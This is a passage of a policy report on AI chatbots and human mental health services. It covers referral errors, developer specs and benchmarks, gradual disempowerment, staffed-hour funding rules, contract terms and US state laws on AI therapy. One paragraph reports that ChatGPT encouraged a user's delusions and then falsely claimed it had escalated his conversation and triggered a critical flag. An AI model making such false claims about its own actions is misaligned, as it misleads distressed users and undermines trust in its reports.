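| Effect on services | It has to guess what the clinic will do with the place | It may urge him to campaign for a clinic when he can barely get up |

The AI system gives the best replies in both cases when it aims for the man's long-term interest, provided that he makes the final decision. Aiming for professional norms works almost as well for the man on the waiting list, but much worse for the man who isn't on one.

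### Over-referral and under-referral

An AI system over-refers when it sends people to help that doesn't exist or that they can't get, and under-refers when it keeps them in the chat even though a person could help them more. Reducing one error can increase the other.

Let p₁ be the chance that someone gets human help if the chatbot recommends it, and p₀ the chance if it doesn't. As before, b_H is the benefit of human help. Let c be the cost of a search that fails, in wasted effort and discouragement. If everyone who gets the recommendation acts on it, the recommendation does more good than harm when:

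(p₁ − p₀)·b_H > (1 − p₁)·c

Suppose human help is worth 1 and a failed search is worth −0.1. Where services exist, the recommendation raises the chance of getting help from 40% to 60%, so the average gain is 0.20 − 0.04 = 0.16. Where there are almost none, it raises the chance from zero to 2%, and people lose 0.078 on average. If 10% of users live in such places, a developer that tests the recommendation on everyone together will find an average gain of about 0.14 and adopt it everywhere, without seeing that it leaves the people with the least access to help worse off on average.

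The loss is larger if the chatbot recommends a professional *instead of* helping. Suppose its support is worth 0.3, as in the earlier examples. A man with no therapist who gets only a recommendation loses about 0.38 in all, mostly because he no longer gets that support.

Developers have incentives to make both mistakes. Engagement brings in revenue, which gives them a reason to keep people in the chat. But OpenAI (2025) listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as one of its goals in the previous year's Model Spec. A recommendation to see a professional serves that goal even if the user can't follow it, because the company can later point out that the chatbot gave the right advice.

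A false promise of referral can be more dangerous than no referral, because someone who believes it may stop looking for help. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses the transcripts of Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT. For almost a month, ChatGPT had encouraged his delusions of saving the world. When Brooks realised this and wanted to report it to OpenAI, ChatGPT falsely said that it would escalate the conversation for internal review. When he doubted this, it insisted, also falsely, that his distress had automatically triggered a critical flag.

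Many referrals also come from features built into the product around the model. Anthropic runs a classifier, a small model that scans conversations on Claude's website for signs of suicide or self-harm and can direct users to human support. OpenAI has added break reminders and ways to find nearby support. These features are useful, but a crisis banner does little for a man who is moderately depressed and in no immediate danger. The features may also be missing when a clinic builds its own chatbot on a developer's model. Transluce found that, apart from such banners, models weren't generally safer in the companies' own apps than through the interface that outside developers use. A clinic would have to add its own banners and a list of places that are open.

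A better reply starts by asking what he has already tried and what help he can get. If there is a waiting list, the chatbot can help him join it and stay on it. If there is no therapist, it can help him with a structured self-help course and encourage him to tell a friend or family doctor how he is doing. It can also explain which signs mean he needs urgent help and how to get it where he lives. In both cases, it keeps helping him after making these suggestions.

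Most published tests are better at detecting under-referral. DistressBench, the crisis test that found many incomplete referrals, and Transluce's evaluation both treat connecting people to human support as good behaviour. Transluce reports that newer models do this considerably more often than older ones. This is probably good for people near a clinic, but it doesn't show whether the advice has improved for everyone else. Both tests use simulated users, so they can't show whether a clinic would have had room.

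### What developers write down and what they test

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company wants models to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to what people intend. This faithfulness is one of five values, along with minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and that care includes following relevant professional norms. OpenAI therefore combines several of the targets in the table and explicitly rejects immediate approval as a target.

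The combination leaves the model to work out the difficult cases. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in such cases. An example with a waiting list would help, because honesty, agency and care all bear on the man's email and may support different responses.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) deals more directly with reliance, which it accepts if the person would endorse it on reflection. When people depend on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants it to provide that support and to show that it cares whether they have other good sources of support. This rule is sensible in places without therapists, since a friend or a sister counts as a source of support. But a lonely man might sincerely endorse a reliance that would worry his sister, and the model has only his account.

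Neither document determines how a model behaves, so the test results matter more. In the October 2025 update, OpenAI reported that a new version of ChatGPT's default model behaved as intended in 97% of difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, up from 50% for the previous version. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) adds that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and cut the share of unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65% to 80%. The improvement was probably real, but OpenAI graded its own model against its own definition of good behaviour, and it has since replaced that model.

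Newer tests cover more ordinary conversations. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents an open test, built with more than 80 licensed experts, that includes everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies. Sword Health, a company that sells digital care, has published a test of 12 models in simulated multi-turn therapy sessions. Conversations with people who have moderate depression usually resemble these more than they resemble emergencies.

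In independent tests, Transluce found that the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of simulated conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. A rate of 36% is still high for a model that people may consult every night. OpenAI and Anthropic made the simulations more realistic by giving Transluce anonymised information on how real users talk about mental health.

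Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations. The models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided undesirable behaviour in only 53.1%. Emotional support was a common strength. The weakest area was helping people learn and develop skills, where the models avoided undesirable behaviour only 16.3% of the time. This weakness is serious for self-help, because people without a therapist have to learn to notice and change their own habits of thought. A model that comforts them well but teaches them poorly could leave them feeling supported but no more able to cope.

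Another model scored the responses in ImpactBench, and it agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. The models' rankings also changed with the weight given to each benchmark, so a clinic shouldn't choose a chatbot by its overall rank. Since these tests score what models write, they can't show whether a chatbot makes people more or less likely to see a therapist. A developer could find out by randomly varying how its chatbot talks about waiting lists and asking consenting users months later whether they got an appointment.

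### Whether a model should consider institutions

The first reason for an AI system to consider its effects on human services is its scale. A therapist who encourages patients to give up their places too early affects a few people, while a popular chatbot gives similar advice to millions. If 30% of the 1.4 million people on England's mental health waiting list used the same chatbot, and a change in its wording persuaded 2% of those users to leave the list, the number of people waiting that ministers see would fall by about 8,400 without anyone having decided that it should.

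*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that governments and economies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because those systems depend on human work. States needed educated workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave them a reason to provide schools and political rights. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could have the same effect by making human labour less necessary, and that people could gradually lose their influence over institutions without any sudden AI takeover.

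Some of this argument fits human services badly. Governments already pay for the care of people who are too ill or too old to work, so economic dependence can't be their only reason for providing it. Other parts fit well. Nurses and counsellors see when a service is failing and complain about it, as the staff of the American eating disorder helpline did before it closed. Replacing them with a chatbot also removes those complaints. Kulveit and colleagues also describe "anticipatory disinvestment," in which people stop investing in human skills because they expect AI to take over. For example, a university might close its therapist training course years before any chatbot can do a therapist's job.

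*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) challenges the theory itself, arguing that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted technological progress. Progress in AI has not stopped so far. In any case, the danger to a clinic doesn't depend on that assumption, because a funder could cite today's chatbots as a reason to cut therapy.

The main practical objection is that a chatbot has no access to budgets. In the man's case, it has no information on whether the clinic will refill his place. The clinic could supply that information, but the chatbot would still have to predict how a funder will react next year, which experienced managers often get wrong.

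There is also a moral objection. If a developer made its chatbot less helpful to keep up demand for therapists, the man with no therapist would get worse answers and still have no therapist. Like the patients in Persad and Emanuel's argument about cheaper drugs, he never agreed to be used as leverage, so treating him this way would wrong him even if the service benefited.

OpenAI objects for a different reason. It wrote in a March 2026 explanation of its approach that benefiting humanity is "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously." If models chose which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be deciding moral questions for everyone who uses them. That concern is easy to understand here, because a chatbot that encouraged a billion people to demand more public spending on therapy would be running a political campaign that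 many of its users disagreed with.

But a developer still influences institutions if it ignores them. If it never teaches its chatbot to mention waiting lists, that choice affects how many people stay on them. The dispute is easier to settle once we separate the model's decisions in a conversation from the developer's choice of how it behaves in general. In a conversation, the chatbot shouldn't give anyone worse help for the sake of a clinic. But when two ways of replying are equally good for users, the developer can choose the one that does less damage to human services. Asking the man whether he could postpone his appointment is a good example, because it is almost no trouble for him.

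This is compatible with OpenAI's position that the general aims in the Model Spec's preamble should help when it is unclear how to apply the rest. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough to stop gradual disempowerment. If they are right, giving chatbots a better aim can reduce the damage to services but can't replace decisions by the people who fund those services.

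### Dividing the duty

One proposal is to divide responsibility among the model, the organisation that deploys it and the funder, with each accountable for its own part even if the others fail. The model should help each person as fully as it can, be honest about its limits and keep open ways to reach other people for help. The organisation should make sure that those who seek that help can get it, and the funder should pay for enough staff.

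If the wait is 18 weeks, the chatbot would work through the man's difficulties with him, explain what it can't do and help him keep or postpone his place. The clinic would give the chatbot the current waiting time, contact him before removing him from the list and offer any place he gave up to someone else. The funder would have to explain any cut in places. OpenAI's Spec lets developers direct their own applications within the company's rules, so a clinic could give its chatbot such instructions now.

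The division keeps political judgements out of private conversations and gives each decision to whoever has the information to make it. It also resembles the institutional safeguards that Ghosh and colleagues prefer, although they would rely less on general chatbots and more on tools built for particular tasks. They point out that a chatbot usually gives one answer, while a search engine lists several sources. A tool that showed the man every service with a free appointment might therefore be more useful than a chatbot that recommended one.

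The biggest gap in this arrangement is that no clinic is involved when people use ChatGPT at home. OpenAI is both the developer and the deployer, but it has no control over how many therapists England employs. It could still take responsibility for some things, such as checking that the services its chatbot recommends are open. It could also publish rough figures on how many users report that they can't get care. That would make some of the hidden need visible again, though users would have to be able to exclude their conversations from the count.

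The chatbot also can't keep routes to human services open where none exist. It should then say so plainly, and help the man with no therapist in reach find support from people he knows. Somebody else has to be responsible for the missing service, though it may be hard to name anyone. A health ministry is the obvious candidate, but if it has never offered therapy in his area, it has no existing service there to protect.

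Honesty about limits will become harder to define as models improve. "I can't replace a therapist" is a good warning from a chatbot that handles mild depression fairly well and severe depression badly. If a later model treats moderate depression as well as a therapist does, repeating the warning to people with moderate depression would be over-referral. Developers need to base such statements on current evidence about each condition, and say when there isn't any.

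Finally, the division relies on funders who may gain from breaking it. Even if the chatbot served every user well, the ministry could still use the drop in demand to justify closing clinics. A better chatbot might even make closures easier to justify, since patients would seem to be coping. Funders will need binding conditions, because they may not act on their good intentions when budgets are tight.

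An evaluator can test the model's part of the arrangement with fairly little effort by writing two versions of each simulated patient. Both have the same symptoms and send the same messages, but one has a place on a waiting list and the other has no service within reach. The evaluator then records whether the model asks what help is available, recommends something the patient can actually get, and keeps helping afterwards. If the model claims to have alerted a human and no such alert exists, the evaluator counts that as a failure.

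The two versions need separate scores. With 100 pairs, a model that always refers people to a therapist would pass the referral part of the test for the 100 patients on waiting lists and fail it for the 100 without a service. A model that never refers anyone would do the reverse. Both would score 50% overall, but the first needs training to stop recommending services that don't exist, while the second needs to learn to refer people when a service exists.

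## Setting conditions in contracts, funding rules and law

A funder has the most influence over an AI service before paying for it. Once a clinic has reorganised its work around the software, the vendor knows that removing it would be expensive. A funder who decides to go ahead should therefore agree conditions with the vendor first. The most important conditions are those that protect the human service, because the new laws on AI therapy don't protect it.

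### How maintenance-of-effort rules work

American grant programmes have long tried to stop recipients from using federal money to replace their own. The closest precedent for AI therapy is the Mental Health Block Grant, which the federal government pays to states for community services. Under the U.S. Code, a state that takes the grant must spend at least as much on these services as it did on average over the previous two years. If it falls short, the federal health department cuts the next grant by the amount of the shortfall.

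The department can waive the rule in extraordinary economic conditions or decide that a state has materially complied, according to *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Block Grant Maintenance of Effort Requirements* from SAMHSA, the agency that runs the grant. Since 2016, a state that falls short has also been able to negotiate an agreement to avoid the cut.

Even strict enforcement wouldn't deter a state that wants to spend less permanently. Suppose a state cuts its annual spending from $100 million to $90 million. In the first year it is $10 million short. In the second, the two-year average has fallen to $95 million, so it is $5 million short. By the third year the floor is $90 million, so the state complies again. It has lost $15 million in grants but saved $20 million in the first two years, and it goes on saving $10 million a year. Federal special education rules prevent this by holding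 a school district, after a shortfall, to the level it should have maintained.

The floor is also not adjusted for inflation. If prices rise 3% a year, a state that spends the same amount each year buys about 14% less care after five years. The U.S. Code has a separate floor for children's mental health services that is still set at each state's 1994 spending, although prices have more than doubled since.

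The rule's main weakness for AI is that it is based on spending rather than staffing, so a state could probably move money from counsellors to chatbot licences and still comply.

### "Supplement, not supplant"

Some grants also forbid recipients from using the money for things they would otherwise have paid for themselves. The best-known example applies to Title I, the federal programme for schools with many poor children. Auditors used to presume a violation if, for instance, a district used the grant to pay a teacher it had paid from its own budget the year before. Since 2015, the law has instead required districts to show that they don't give a school less of their own money because it receives Title I funds.

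The rule hasn't fully prevented displacement. In 2004 the economist Nora Gordon found that changes in Title I money did not affect state and local school funding at first, but local governments offset a substantial part of those changes within three years. A district can offset an increase without an obvious cut by raising its own spending more slowly.

Grant recipients can also meet a spending requirement by counting money that others spend. Under the main federal cash welfare programme, states may count some spending by charities towards their own share. An AI grant with the same loophole might let a clinic count donated software as its contribution while cutting therapist jobs.

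### A rule that counts staffed hours

A funder can avoid several of these problems by counting hours instead of dollars. Suppose a clinic's therapists have averaged 20,000 hours a year with patients. A rule for an AI mental health grant might read:

1. During the grant and for two years afterwards, the clinic will provide at least 20,000 staffed hours a year. This is its average for the three years before it announced the AI service.
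2. A staffed hour is an hour that a qualified clinician employed by the clinic spends with patients in person, by phone or by video. Time spent supervising software doesn't count.
3. The clinic will not use the grant for anything it already pays for, and will offer any place that an AI user gives up to someone on the waiting list within four weeks.
4. If the clinic falls short, it will repay one and a half times the cost of the missing hours. The floor will stay at 20,000.
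5. An independent reviewer may lower the floor if the clinic has advertised posts at the going rate and can't fill them, or if surveys show that fewer local people need help. A shorter waiting list is not enough.

If the clinic cut 3,000 hours and provided only 17,000, at a cost of $100 an hour, it would save $300,000 and owe $450,000. The funder must be able to collect that money. Chatbots are cheap, so the AI grant might be only $200,000. If the clinic could lose only that grant, it would still be $100,000 better off after cutting the hours. The rule should therefore be a condition of the clinic's main therapy funding, which it can't afford to lose.

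The commissioner should also publish a commitment to fund the 20,000 hours, because a clinic can't provide them if its budget falls by 15%.

A floor on hours gives the clinic less reason to find out whether it could treat people equally well in less time, and a manager could pad appointments to reach the total. The funder should therefore also track completed courses of treatment, and reconsider the floor when the grant ends. A floor also does nothing for a county with no therapists, where it would be zero. There the funder could require the provider to add human help, such as a half-time counsellor by the end of the first year.

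### What else to put in the contract

The commissioner should insist on essential features before signing. Yoo and colleagues explain that a software company plans its work around all its customers, so it may never make a change that only one agency wants. If the chatbot can't show local waiting times or transfer someone to the clinic, a promise to add the missing feature later is worth little without a deadline and a penalty.

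Someone also has to be responsible for safety. NHS England requires both the maker of a health IT system and the organisation using it to appoint a Clinical Safety Officer, a senior registered clinician who is accountable for the safety documents. An American commissioner could require the same. The contract should also require new safety tests whenever the underlying model changes.

Patients using the chatbot need a guaranteed way to reach a human within a set time. Suppose 5,000 people use it and 2% ask for a person each week. At 20 minutes each, those 100 conversations take about 33 hours, which two workers could handle. But keeping one person available around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time staff before allowing for holidays. A small clinic would do better to share a night line with neighbouring clinics. The commissioner can check that patients can reach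 someone by sending test messages at 3am.

The clinic should publish every month its waiting times, its staffed hours and the number of people who left the waiting list without treatment. It should also report results by severity of illness and by income, combining very small groups to protect privacy. The results should cover everyone who started using the chatbot, including those who stopped.

Approval should expire on a fixed date, as it does for the intake tools that NICE approved for three years. The vendor then has to produce evidence to keep the contract, rather than the commissioner needing evidence to end it.

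The contract also has to cover what happens if the vendor closes, as several makers of health apps already have. It could require six months' notice and a list of current users who have agreed to let the clinic contact them. Software buyers sometimes ask for a third party to hold a copy of the code, but this may not help with a chatbot. Smaller therapy apps often run on models from OpenAI or other companies, according to KFF Health News, and the code is of little use without the model. The clinic also needs enough staff, or an agreement with another clinic, to look after people whose treatment is interrupted.

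Finally, whoever ends the service should write down what happened, so that others considering a similar tool do not have to start again. Yoo and colleagues cite a federal audit that found the Department of Veterans Affairs had retired an AI tool for suicide prevention without documenting what it had learned.

### What current laws forbid and require

The United States has no federal statute on AI therapy, but many states have passed laws. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, a survey published by an app maker, counts six states with laws on AI therapy or mental health chatbots and eleven with laws on companion chatbots. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, adds Colorado and Maine to the first six but leaves out Utah, which regulates these chatbots without banning them.

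| Law | What it forbids | What it requires | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, August 2025 | Offering therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it; letting AI treat clients or detect their emotions | Written notice and consent before AI processes recorded sessions | Up to $10,000 per violation |
| Nevada, July 2025 | Presenting AI as a therapist or doctor; offering AI programmed to provide professional mental health care; using AI as a school counsellor | State guidance on finding care and using AI safely | Up to $15,000 per violation |
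| Utah, May 2025 | Selling users' health information; targeting adverts using what they type | Disclosure that the chatbot is AI before use, after seven days away and on request | Up to $2,500 per violation |
| California's SB 243, enacted in 2025 | Operating a companion chatbot without a protocol for suicidal users | Disclosure that it is AI; break reminders for known minors | Harmed users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |

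The strictest text is the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*. It lets therapists use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but not for therapeutic communication with clients. The ban covers offering "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy," even if a therapist reads every message. A clinic therefore probably can't give patients a supervised chatbot while they wait for therapy.

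People in Illinois can still use ChatGPT at home. The Act exempts self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy, although it is unclear whether a general chatbot qualifies. The ban therefore applies most clearly to supervised tools such as Therabot, which produced the best trial results. Meanwhile, people keep using chatbots that no clinician monitors.

Enforcement seems limited so far, and the Illinois regulator doesn't appear to have announced any fines under the Act. States can also use older licensing laws, as Pennsylvania did when it sued over Character.AI's psychiatrist bots. In *Pennsylvania Just Sued a Chatbot for Practicing Medicine Without a License*, Ruttenberg (2026) urges other states to follow Pennsylvania's example.

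WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that California has since added to its rules with SB 1119, signed in September, which requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots and lets children sue if a violation harms them. The legislature also passed SB 903, which would have restricted AI in therapy much as Illinois does, but LegiScan's *CA SB903* records that the governor vetoed it on 30 September.

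State AI laws may not last. President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, though *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reports that Illinois and other states are doing so anyway. A condition in a funder's own contract is probably less exposed to this dispute than a law that binds every company.

### Medical device rules

American and British device regulators look mainly at what the maker says a product is for. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate a chatbot as a medical device if its maker sells it to treat depression, but generally not if the maker offers it for stress or general wellbeing. The FDA had not authorised any generative AI device for mental health when its outside advisers met to discuss the subject in November 2025.

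This gives companies a reason to choose their words carefully. KFF Health News found about 45 AI therapy apps in Apple's App Store in March. One had "therapy" in its name, but its privacy policy said it did not provide treatment. Charlotte Blease, who specialises in trial design for digital health products, told KFF Health News that the FDA gives companies no rigorous advice on how to test them. The federal health department replied that AI products subject to FDA rules need reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness before going on sale. Both statements can be true, because a company may have to show that its chatbot works without knowing what evidence would be enough.

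Britain's regulator, the MHRA, also treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. In 2025 it published guidance on applying this test to digital mental health tools. Makers of the lowest-risk devices can mostly declare their own compliance. Neither country's rules cover a general chatbot just because people use it as a therapist, so a commissioner shouldn't assume that a regulator has checked it.

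### Safe tools and unfunded services

These laws mostly govern the safety of the tool, the claims companies make and users' privacy. The Illinois Act has no funding provisions, and Moen's summaries of the Nevada and Utah laws mention no protection for clinics' budgets. Nevada's ban on AI school counsellors comes closest to protecting a human job but, as Moen describes it, doesn't require schools to employ a counsellor. An Illinois county could close its clinic without breaking the Act, as long as it didn't offer AI therapy in its place.

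The law can still affect funding indirectly. If a clinic can't legally replace a therapist with a chatbot, its funder has one less excuse to cut the post. But the funder can still save money by letting the waiting list grow.

### Whether bans take help away

The usual objection to a ban is that it removes help from people who have no alternative. *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, a press release from Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 903, acknowledges that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers, but the bill would not have added any providers.

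The objection is weaker against bans that leave general chatbots available, since people can still get emotional support from ChatGPT, but stronger where a ban stops clinics from offering something safer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 903* (2026), quotes hospitals and doctors who feared the bill would also restrict screening tools that direct patients to the right care. These groups had an interest in using such tools, and the therapists' associations and health workers' union that sponsored the bill had an interest in protecting their members' work.

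Supporters of strict rules can reply that weak ones make a lower tier of care permanent. Under rules like Utah's, a health department could give poor patients a chatbot indefinitely, as long as the chatbot identifies itself as AI and their data stays private. Telling patients that they are talking to software doesn't help them find a therapist. Once this arrangement is legally acceptable, the department has little reason to offer anything better.

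This is a good reason to put obligations on the department, but a weak one for banning the chatbot, because a ban wouldn't get the woman a therapist. A better law would let adults use reasonably safe chatbots for themselves. It would also require any publicly funded service that offers a chatbot to show that the chatbot helps and to maintain its staffed hours. The version of SB 903 that the committee analysed had a useful exception for direct communication with patients through tools the FDA had approved for that purpose, and it also exempted research. Illinois has neither exception, so researchers there might not be able to run trials to test whether a supervised chatbot is worth allowing.

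People who use chatbots for mental health don't seem to object to regulation. Insurance Journal's *6 in 10 New Jerseyans Want Regulations Around AI and Mental Health* describes a poll of 1,568 adults in which nearly 60% supported rules on how chatbots respond to people seeking mental health advice. Support was nearly three-quarters among those who had used AI for this purpose. But the poll didn't compare types of regulation, and users who want safer answers may not want the state to take the chatbot away.

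For now, a commissioner in Illinois can buy AI for notes, billing and scheduling, and use the minimum number of staffed hours to prevent the time saved from leading to job cuts. A commissioner in Utah could also offer a chatbot to people waiting for therapy, with the same minimum in place.
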